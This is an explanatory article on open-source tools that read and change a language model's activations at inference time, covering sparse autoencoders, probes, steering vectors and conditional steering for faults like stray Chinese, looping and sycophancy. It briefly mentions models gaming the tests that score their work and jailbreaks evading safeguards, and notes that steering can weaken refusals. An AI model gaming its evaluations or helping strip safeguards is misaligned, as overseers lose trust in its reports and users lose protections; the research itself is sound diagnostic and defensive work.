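# Open-source tools that diagnose and correct model behaviour at inference time, and their dual use

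## Open weights and what can be changed while a model runs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on a large amount of text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them. Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model on their own hardware, inspect the intermediate numbers it computes, and change those numbers before the answer appears.

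Since at least 2022, researchers and companies have released free software that they use to find out why a model gives a false or flattering answer and to correct the fault without retraining it. These tools are dual use because the same operations can weaken a model's safeguards (the trained refusals and external filters that developers add to stop it from giving harmful help). People who work on AI policy disagree about how freely anyone should publish the tools, and about whether developers should publish the weights of capable models at all.

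### From a prompt to the next word

Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers (a vector) from a table in the model's weights. In Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for looking inside models and adjusting them, describe each layer as two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" can carry something about France only because attention moved it there. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add to the vector they receive and leave the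 old contents in the sum:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the state that enters layer $l$. (The formula omits a rescaling step, as Zhang and colleagues do for simplicity.) The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

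After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 of them. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

A model's weights stay the same from one pass to the next. Its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token, depend on the prompt and disappear when the run ends. A person can change an activation without changing the stored weights.

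Changing activations while a model runs is practical because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A vector added to the stream at layer 15 stays in the sum that later layers work from. Single numbers in an activation rarely mean much alone, so many researchers assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space. Some look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

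### Who can read activations, change them and watch the model's use

"Open" has several meanings in AI. The Centre for Future Generations report *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and train further. According to the report, developers often call a release open when they have shared only the weights and withheld the training data or much of the code.

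In ordinary software, open source means that the public gets the source code, the form in which a programmer would change the program. Weights fit this definition poorly. People write the Linux kernel's code and can reliably rebuild the program from it, whereas a model's weights come from a training process that even its creators struggle to repeat. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, therefore asks for the weights, the code that built the dataset, the training code, all the training data that the developer can legally share, and a detailed description of the data it can't. The organisation's board approved the definition in October 2024, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia and OLMo, two models from non-profit laboratories, met it and that Llama 2 and Mixtral did not.

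Llama 2 is as accessible as OLMo to someone who wants to intervene in a running model, because reading and changing activations requires only the weights and enough code to run them. The training data helps explain how a fault got into the model.

When a model is available only through a company's interface, the user sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. The company holds the weights, so only it can read or change activations, unless it chooses to offer customers some of that control. It can also log requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes weights gives all of this up because, as Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall the copies.

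| What a person has | Who can read activations | Who can change them | Who can observe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the person's own hardware | That person | That person | That person; the developer cannot |
| Open weights that a hosting company runs for customers | The host | The host | The host; the original developer cannot |
| Open-source software, such as a steering toolkit | Nobody, until someone loads a model whose weights they hold | Whoever runs the software on such a model | Whoever runs it; its publisher sees downloads at most |
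| A company's interface to a closed model | The company | The company | The company |

An AI system that meets the full open-source definition belongs in the same row as other open weights.

### Four places to control a model

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, present an open-source toolkit from IBM for adjusting language models, one that they acknowledge others could misuse. They sort the methods by where each one acts. If $p_\theta(x)$ stands for a model with weights $\theta$ that responds to a prompt $x$, the four places are these:

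- Input control, $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$, changes the prompt. A user who wants answers in a certain format can put a few examples of it in front of the question. The weights stay as they were.
- Structural control, $p_{\theta'}(x)$, changes the weights or adds parts to the network. A firm might train a model further on its own customer letters until it writes in the house style. The model that runs afterwards has different parameters, $\theta'$.
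- State control, $p_\theta^h(x)$, changes activations, or the weighting that attention gives to different tokens, during the forward pass. Miehling and colleagues use it against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The weights stay as they were.
- Output control, $d(p_\theta)(x)$, changes how the program chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. In IBM Research's *Lightweight tools for 'steering' LLMs down the right path*, the example is a method that moves the text away from toxic language token by token, for a business that needs a polite tone. The weights stay as they were.

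The sycophancy example illustrates state control. A user introduces herself as a well-known researcher with firm views on her field, then asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. Llama 2 7B Chat agreed. Miehling and colleagues had taken the average difference between the model's activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers as a steering vector, a direction associated with sycophancy. When they subtracted this vector during the run, the model replied that it had no personal opinions and that the field had reached no consensus. They call this reply more balanced, which seems fair, although it is a single example and also rather evasive.

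The toolkit does this with hooks. A hook is a small piece of code attached to a point in the network. During the forward pass, it receives the activation at that point and returns an altered one. Miehling and colleagues describe state control as "ephemeral" because once the hook is removed, the next run uses the original model again.

The four places also require different kinds of access. Anyone who can type a prompt has input control, even over a closed model. Output control requires at least the token probabilities or control over how the program samples from them. State control requires access to the inside of the network, and this is where open weights most expand what an outsider can do without retraining.

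The order matters when a developer combines several controls on one model. In IBM's *Steering pipelines*, the toolkit applies structural changes first, so that any steering of activations takes the new weights into account. A steering vector is computed from a particular set of weights and may not work as well on a retrained version of the same model.

### Temporary changes and permanent ones

An inference-time intervention changes the prompt, the activations or the choice of tokens without changing the stored weights. Fine-tuning resumes training on new examples and saves a new set of weights. Permanent weight editing also changes the stored weights, but with little or no training. The editor identifies which weights to alter, for example to replace an outdated fact, and overwrites them with new values.

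Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular kind of fine-tuning, is hard to classify under this division. It freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$. People often share the thin matrices as a separate file, so the original weights may remain unchanged on disk. IBM still classes these adapters as structural, since the network that runs has extra trained parameters.

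Fine-tuning, LoRA and steering are also mathematically similar. A typical step inside a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, the bias, giving $Wh + b$. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes all three methods as additions to this result. Fine-tuning a single layer adds $\Delta W h + \Delta b$, LoRA adds $BAh$, and steering adds a constant vector. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, fine-tuning has about 16.8 million numbers to adjust, a LoRA of rank 8 has 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096.

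The mathematical difference is that a change to the weight matrix shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the input, while a plain steering vector adds the same shift every time. Even this difference is small. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, treats the simplest possible LoRA, of rank 1, as a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) does the reverse, deriving steering vectors from weight updates by calculating how a layer's output begins to change as the update grows from zero. This approximation should be most accurate for small updates.

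The three methods are hard to tell apart by their effects on a model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues applied each one to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and gradually increased its strength. The curve for the model's leaning towards the target concept had a similar shape under all three methods, and so did the curve for its general competence.

### A steering vector folded into the weights

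If steering only adds a constant, then someone can store the constant. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, built a method to make Meta's LLaMA models more truthful. During each prediction they shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, in directions associated with true answers. They noticed that however many heads they shifted, the total for each layer came to one fixed vector $v$. Since

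$$Wh + b + v = Wh + (b + v),$$

they could write the shift into the bias once and dispense with the run-time code.

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts an intervention for Llama 2 7B in two forms. The user likenneth offers a complete copy of the model with the intervention built in, called *honest_llama2_chat_7B*. The user zhengxuanzenwu offers the intervention alone, called *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, as a file of about 0.14 MB. At 16 bits per parameter, the full model is roughly 14 GB, about a hundred thousand times larger. A steering library applies the smaller file to Meta's original model while it runs, and text generation then takes about 1.8 times as long as usual.

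Developers can fold linear transformations into the weights as well as constants. *MidSteer* (2026) describes how to multiply a fixed linear transformation of the activations into the weight matrix of the layer that produces them. This adds no computation per run, and the paper recommends it when a developer wants the same safety policy on every request.

Folding a steering vector into the weights as a bias cannot reproduce everything a hook can do. A bias acts on every token, including those in the prompt, so folding reproduces a steering vector exactly only if the run-time version also acts on every token. The sycophancy method in IBM's toolkit does not, because it acts only on the tokens after the user's prompt. Another method in the toolkit strengthens the model's attention to the instructions in a prompt, and nobody can know which tokens those are until the prompt arrives. IBM's CAST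 steers only when the activations match a condition, for example that the prompt contains hate speech, and a constant in the weights cannot express such a condition. An editor could ship the rule as custom code with the weights, but this would again be structural control because it changes the architecture.

Although the folded model's arithmetic comes from steering, it is a permanent modification because the change is stored in the parameters and is copied with the file. Anyone who downloads it needs no steering library, and has no hook to remove or strength setting to turn down. They could undo the edit by comparing the file with Meta's original, but only if they knew about the edit. The uploader, likenneth, discloses it on the model's page, but the file format doesn't require this. A site that screened uploads for steering files would catch the 0.14 MB version and miss the 14 GB one, although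 both carry the same correction.

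## Finding the internal cause of a fault

A developer who wants to correct a fault by changing activations first has to find out which activations to change. Suppose a model receives a question in English and answers in English, except for one stray Chinese word. Among the millions of numbers that the model computed for that answer, there may be a pattern that explains the slip. A developer can make three claims about such a pattern, each harder to establish than the one before:

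- The pattern accompanies the fault. It is stronger in answers that contain a stray Chinese word.
- The pattern predicts the fault. Someone who sees only the pattern can tell which answers will go wrong, without many false alarms.
- Changing the pattern changes the fault. When the developer removes it, the Chinese word disappears, and removing an unrelated pattern makes little difference.

Only the last claim is about a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody prevents the storm by holding the needle still.

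### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers often look for these patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In April 2026 Alibaba released SAEs for seven of its open-weight models, which have between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters. The Qwen Team's technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), explains how the team built the SAEs and what it used them for.

An SAE belongs to one layer of one model. The SAEs for Qwen3 8B take an activation $x$ of 4,096 numbers from the residual stream and process it in three steps:

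1. The encoder compares $x$ with 65,536 learned patterns and gives each a score, $f = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$.
2. A top-k rule keeps the 50 largest scores and sets the other 65,486 to zero. The result is a mostly empty list $a$. (A second version keeps 100.)
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation. Each entry $i$ in the dictionary has its own direction $d_i$ in activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the surviving entries, each multiplied by its score: $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i d_i$.

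Each of the 65,536 entries is a feature. A feature is active on a token, or "fires", when its score survives the selection.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ across a large sample of text, which Alibaba Cloud puts at half a billion tokens for Qwen-Scope. Developers do not specify which concepts the SAE should find. They hope that limiting each token to 50 features will lead training to directions that represent things that recur in text, such as a language or a topic.

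The release contains 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models, and each group has one SAE per layer. Based on the layer counts in the report, that makes 544 SAEs. Six of the models are base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's technical paper on a similar release, uses another design to keep the list short. This design, called JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and sets any score below it to zero. The number of active features can then vary from token to token, whereas the top-k rule fixes it.

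A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct data well and still miss most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. In the conference version, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real language models may differ from the synthetic data, and nobody has a list of their true features to check against. It seems safest to treat a feature as a candidate that still needs testing.

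### Choosing which feature to test

With tens of thousands of features per layer, a developer needs a way to pick out the few that might matter. *Qwen-Scope* describes two.

The first is to contrast examples. The developer collects one set of texts that show the fault or property and another set that don't, runs both through the model and the SAE, and compares the average activation of each feature. For a language $L$, the score of feature $s$ is

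$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation on text in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ is its mean over the other languages. The features with the highest scores are the candidates.

Contrasting two sets of prompts picks up any difference between them, including ones the developer did not intend. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another. Using SAE features, they found that the datasets also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket. A developer who missed this might have mistaken a bracket feature for a sign of harmful intent.

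The other approach starts from the features. Software collects the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and a second language model describes what they have in common. The developer can then search the descriptions for anything that resembles the fault. This scales to very large dictionaries and doesn't require the developer to define the fault in advance, but each description is inferred from only a few passages and may be wrong.

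### A slip into Chinese

*Qwen-Scope* diagnoses the stray-Chinese fault in one example, where a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the SAE's features by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, near the top. They suppressed it while the model generated the answer again, and the Chinese disappeared.

A single repaired answer is weak evidence. The systematic evidence comes from *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which covers five models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. Several of its authors also built Qwen-Scope, and the Qwen-Scope report presents the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

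Deng and colleagues gave the models prompts in six languages whose answers should have contained no Chinese. They searched the answers for Chinese script, because ordinary language-detection software can miss a single character. All the model families sometimes produced Chinese, most often in Thai and Arabic answers.

They then aligned the faulty answers at the first Chinese token and averaged the Chinese feature's score at each position before it. They used the encoder's raw score because the later steps discard negative scores. In all five models, the average rose over the tokens leading up to the switch to Chinese.

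The feature therefore accompanies the fault and begins to rise before it, but it is less clear whether it predicts the fault. Deng and colleagues averaged only over answers that switched to Chinese, so the curve cannot show how often the score rises without a switch. A developer would need that number to use the feature as an alarm.

Deng and colleagues then tested whether the feature caused the switch into Chinese. At the token just before the switch, they subtracted some of the feature's direction from the residual stream in the model's last layer and let the model continue. The rate of slips into Chinese fell, and it fell further as they subtracted more. Subtracting an English feature in the same way barely changed the rate. A large enough push in almost any direction might disturb the next token, so this contrast suggests that the effect depended on which direction they subtracted.

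The experiment provides less evidence about why the model favoured Chinese. A Chinese-language feature in the last layer is very close to the output and may do little more than indicate that the next token will be Chinese. Deng and colleagues also had to subtract a large amount of the feature to get a strong effect. They think this is because related features in earlier layers also encode the language, and they warn that large changes, or changes to many layers, can damage the model's other abilities.

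They therefore turned to fine-tuning, with a penalty whenever the features of an unwanted language scored too high. With the larger of two training sets, Qwen3 1.7B slipped into Chinese in 0.22% of answers, compared with 0.81% after ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement was smaller in Qwen3 8B, from 0.96% to 0.66%. These results support the diagnosis, because suppressing the same features by a different method also reduced the fault.

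Researchers at Universitas Indonesia and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence provide some independent support. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that some features are tied to single languages, mostly in the middle and late layers, and influence which language a model writes in. The paper did not study accidental switching.

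### A toxicity detector built from features

*Qwen-Scope* evaluates its toxicity detector only on prediction, testing whether a few features can recognise toxic text without further training. The team used a public dataset in 13 languages, with about 5,000 examples for each. In each language, they used 4,000 examples to choose features and the remaining 1,000 to test the detector, with both sets split evenly between toxic and clean text.

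For each feature, the method takes the share of toxic texts on which it fires at least once, subtracts the share of clean texts on which it fires, and keeps up to ten features with the largest difference. The detector then labels a new text toxic if any of these features fires on any token. Its best F1 score in English was above 0.90 for both Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a detector catches with the share of its toxic labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

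A reviewer can trace each alarm to a particular feature, layer and token, which is harder with an ordinary classifier. The method also needs few examples. The detector kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the data for choosing features. Features chosen on English text worked well on Russian and French, but noticeably worse on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

The detector's score is a little too high because the team reported the result from the layer that did best on the test examples. The effect is probably small, since they showed that a developer can usually pick that layer, or one nearly as good, using only the selection data.

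The balanced test set matters more. A detector that catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would have an F1 of 0.90 on this test. But if only one message in a hundred is toxic, it would flag 90 toxic messages and 990 clean ones out of 10,000. Anyone who wanted to use it on real traffic would have to choose a stricter rule and measure it again.

The team did not test whether suppressing these features makes a model's writing less toxic. The detector reads existing text, and a feature that helps detect toxic language can have little influence on whether the model produces it.

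### When the same feature serves wanted and unwanted behaviour

Language models occasionally get stuck repeating the same passage until they reach the length limit. To find features connected with this, *Qwen-Scope* collected answers in which it had happened and compared the SAE's features at each repeated token's first and last occurrences. Because the token is the same in both places, it cannot explain any difference in the features.

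A few features increased sharply. In an example from Qwen3 8B, one of them stayed near zero throughout a normal answer, but in a faulty answer it jumped at about the point where the loop began and stayed high. The team then suppressed these features in answers prone to looping, which reduced the repetition, and amplified them in normal answers, which produced it. This result is strong by the standard of the three claims, and stronger than the one for Chinese, where Deng and colleagues report only suppression.

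The team found that the features involved in looping also fire when a user asks the model to repeat a question before answering it, and when the model restates the options of a multiple-choice question. They had expected looping and ordinary repetition to involve different features, but these features seem to stand for repetition in general. They help cause the fault, but they do not distinguish it from behaviour that users want.

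The Chinese feature has the same limitation, since it presumably also fires on Chinese text that a user has asked for. But a developer can usually tell from the prompt which language the answer should be in, and Deng and colleagues relied on this when they left Chinese training texts out of their penalty. It is much harder to specify in advance which repetitions are wanted, so *Qwen-Scope* does not penalise the repetition features in the same way.

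After failing to get better answers by steering, the team used the features to produce the fault, endless repetition, on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a prompt, and the training software adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Endless repetition seldom appears in the generated answers, so the model gets little practice in avoiding it. The team steered one answer in each group towards repetition so that training could push the model away from it. In all three models they tried, repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on general benchmarks were mixed. For Qwen3 8B, the score for multilingual mathematics rose by about two points and the score for following instructions fell by about two.

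### Linear probes and the doubts about SAEs

A developer who already knows what to look for has a much simpler option. A linear probe is a formula with one weight for each number in the activation:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The developer gathers activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits $w$ and $b$ to separate them. Fitting and running a probe takes little compute and doesn't require an SAE.

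In a March 2025 write-up, Smith and colleagues compared how well the two methods recognise harmful intent in a user's request, including when the user had added a jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards). They fitted their detectors to Google's Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the first set. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental details.

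The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

When Smith and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, it also did significantly worse on the new data than a probe fitted to the original activation $x$. Since the method was the same in both cases, the likely reason is that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent when it compressed the activation.

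Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that SAEs at first looked promising for several jobs, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods then did about as well. In a post about that work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative for comparison. This is a reason for some caution about Qwen-Scope's toxicity detector, because the team does not report how well a probe fitted to the same 4,000 examples performs.

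The results on harmful intent and toxicity are compatible. Toxic text often contains recognisable words, while a jailbreak can hide a harmful request in harmless-looking ones, so a few features may be enough to detect toxicity but not harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field, and their team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. They cited their own results and other groups' negative findings on probing, steering, and removing knowledge from models. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring mysterious failures.

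A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what the developer has already thought of. It also shows only that information is present in an activation, not that the model uses it. *Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for the ICML 2026 conference, argues that SAEs are less effective for acting on known concepts and especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This fits the evidence fairly well. For a fault that nobody has explained yet, such as the looping answers, an SAE gives the developer a starting point. Once the developer has a hypothesis and labelled examples, a probe is probably the better detector.

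### What Gemma Scope 2 adds

Google DeepMind released a large new set of SAEs in December 2025, nine months after that decision. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the interpretability team repeats that basic research on SAEs is no longer a priority but says it still hopes the release will be useful to others. The release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, and producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

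The first of three additions that matter for diagnosis is a set of SAEs for the chat versions of the models, which the team trained further on the models' own answers to real users' prompts. Most users use the chat version of a model, and Smith and colleagues had found that chat training made their SAEs better detectors.

Second, the tools cover more of each layer. Qwen-Scope's SAEs read only the residual stream, while Gemma Scope 2 has separate SAEs for what the attention block and the feed-forward block each contribute. It also has transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input through a small number of active features. Because a transcoder approximates a step of the computation, rather than describing the model's state at one point as an SAE does, a developer can use it to investigate which earlier features led to the one that appeared just before the fault.

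The third is a set of tools that span several layers. McDougall and colleagues note that one concept can be spread over features in several layers, so each single-layer SAE captures it only partly. The Chinese features may be an example, given how much Deng and colleagues had to subtract in the last layer. For every model, the release includes crosscoders, which fit a single dictionary to four layers at once. Transcoders that cover all layers exist only for the two smallest models, because they take a lot of compute to train.

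### Whether readable features steer better

A developer looking through a dictionary will naturally prefer features with clear descriptions. This makes sense if the features people can understand are also the ones that control the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026) by training 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity (from about 50 to 820 active features per token).

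Each SAE received one score for interpretability and one for steering. To measure interpretability, a language model wrote a description of a feature from some examples, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the feature. More accurate predictions gave a higher score. To measure steering, Wang and colleagues amplified a feature while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the feature's concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is close to zero if any rating is.

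They then compared the SAEs in pairs to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they are unrelated. Across all 4,005 pairs, $\tau_b$ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

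The link was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features, and disappeared in those with 520 or more. Qwen-Scope's SAEs have 50 or 100 active features, which puts them at the end of this range where the link was strongest.

Many features do almost nothing when amplified, and these might have blurred the comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. Using only features with a large effect more than doubled each model's average steering score, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B, although the best average was still only 0.40 out of 2. With these features, the link to interpretability almost disappeared (coefficient 0.08, confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22).

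The evidence is weak for the abstract's further claim that the relationship can become negative, since the coefficient fell below zero in some subgroups but was not statistically significant in any of them. The safer reading is that, among features that affect the output, a good interpretability score is a poor predictor of how well an SAE will steer.

For diagnosis, a description such as "Chinese text" is therefore a reason to test a feature but cannot replace the test. However, the study compared average scores for whole SAEs, so it cannot show whether clearly described features steer better or worse than obscure ones in the same SAE. Smith and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that such averages can also mislead. They give a feature that fires constantly and has no clear meaning the same weight as one that hardly ever fires, although the constant one affects far more of the text.

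## Correcting a model's behaviour while it runs

Deng and colleagues used an SAE to find a direction, then subtracted it to reduce slips into Chinese. A developer who already knows which behaviour to correct can find a direction with less computation, by taking the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples. Applying it takes one vector addition per token in the chosen layer.

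### Making a steering vector

Researchers call the usual recipe the difference of means. It has four steps:

1. The developer collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 of each.
2. The model processes every text, and software records the activation $h$ at one layer.
3. The software averages the activations in each set, which gives $\bar{h}_{\text{with}}$ for the texts that show the behaviour and $\bar{h}_{\text{without}}$ for the rest, and subtracts the second average from the first:
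$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$
4. It divides the result by its own length, so that $d = v/\lVert v \rVert$ has length 1.

While the model runs, a hook replaces each activation with

$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive value makes the behaviour more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. Some developers skip the division in the fourth step, but *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which steers models towards particular languages, treats it as critical. Raw differences vary in length between layers and languages, so without the division the same $\alpha$ could have a weak effect in one layer and a very strong effect in another.

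Averaging removes what the two sets have in common and keeps every difference between them, including accidental ones such as the closing brackets that Smith and colleagues found in their prompts. The choice of examples therefore matters more than any part of the formula.

This approach comes from two methods from 2023. One of them, activation addition (ActAdd), used a single pair of prompts. In an example from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), the expanded version of the paper, the researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added the result near the start of another prompt. A similar vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL, an old, small model, write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. The researchers had to search for a suitable layer and strength,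 and the steered text was often less fluent.

A vector made from one pair also captures whatever is specific to those two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter for the behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Making a vector for Llama 2 7B took less than five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), because the model only has to process the examples, without any training.

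Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the four-step recipe applied to matched examples, since averaging the paired differences gives the same result as subtracting one average from the other. CAA remains in use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the common methods and adopts the CAA construction because it is simpler and well supported.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well different methods make a model answer in a chosen language, offers some evidence for that preference. Its score combines whether the answer is in the right language and whether it is relevant to the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 32 languages, difference-of-means vectors scored 84.5 out of 100. Directions taken from linear probes scored 48.6, and a difference of means computed on SAE features scored 42.3. Asking for the language in the prompt scored 67.7. The steering results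 use the best settings the team found for each method, which probably raises their scores slightly relative to prompting.

It is surprising that probes did poorly, since Smith and colleagues found them to be the better detectors. A likely reason is that a probe only has to separate two sets of activations, for which a small but reliable difference is enough. The difference of means points from the average of one set to the average of the other, which is closer to what a correction needs.

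Steering did badly in the languages that Llama presumably knows least. It scored 15.6 in Maltese and 49.8 in Swahili, compared with 68.7 and 83.8 for prompting. *CLaS-Bench* also measures only steering towards a language, whereas a developer whose model slips into the wrong language may want to steer away from it.

### Subtracting an unwanted language

Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose that its average activation is $(4, 5, 2)$ on Chinese text and $(1, 1, 2)$ on text in other languages. The difference is $(3, 4, 0)$, which has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so

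$$d = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0).$$

The third number has the same average in both sets and drops out.

The model is now writing an English answer and reaches a token with $h = (1, 2, 3)$. The projection of $h$ onto $d$ measures how far the activation points in the Chinese direction:

$$d \cdot h = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0 \times 3 = 2.2$$

The developer sets $\alpha = -2$, which subtracts $2d$:

$$h' = (1, 2, 3) - (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0) = (-0.2,\ 0.4,\ 3)$$

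The new projection is $0.6 \times (-0.2) + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Because $d$ has length 1, the projection falls by the amount subtracted. The third number, which might represent the subject of the sentence, stays at 3. In a real model, other concepts overlap with $d$ to some extent, so a correction rarely leaves them all unchanged.

Real language vectors use the same arithmetic. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) uses them against language confusion, the research term for answers in the wrong language or answers that switch between languages.

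### Steering only when a condition holds

Plain subtraction applies the same change to every token. Suppose the next token in the toy example has $h = (1, 0, 3)$, with a projection of only 0.6. Subtracting $2d$ would take the projection to −1.4, a large change to a token that hardly pointed towards Chinese.

Conditional steering applies the change only if the activation passes a test. With a threshold of 1.5, the rule is

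$$h' = \begin{cases} h - 2d & \text{if } d \cdot h > 1.5 \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first token, at 2.2, is above the threshold and moves to 0.2. The second, at 0.6, stays as it was.

This rule has an odd side effect. A token at 1.6 drops to −0.4, while a token at 1.4 keeps its full projection and ends up more Chinese than its neighbour. Capping avoids the jump by removing only the excess over the threshold $\tau$. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which tries to stop models from gaming the tests that score their work, gives the formula as

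$$h' = h - \max(0,\ d \cdot h - \tau)\, d.$$

The paper also uses the reverse, a floor, which raises any projection that is too low. This suits a developer who wants the model to include something it would otherwise leave out.

| Token | Projection at the start | After plain subtraction of $2d$ | After conditional subtraction, threshold 1.5 | After a cap at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2, 3)$ | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
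| $(1, 0, 3)$ | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All of these rules would also suppress Chinese that the user has asked for. A developer can avoid this by testing one direction and changing another. CAST, the conditional method in IBM's toolkit, uses a condition vector to test the context and a behaviour vector to make the correction. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes CAST as adding the behaviour vector when the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it lies between −1 and 1. If $d$ were the condition vector, the two toy tokens would score 0.59 and 0.19. For the language fault, a better condition vector would represent prompts that call for an English answer.

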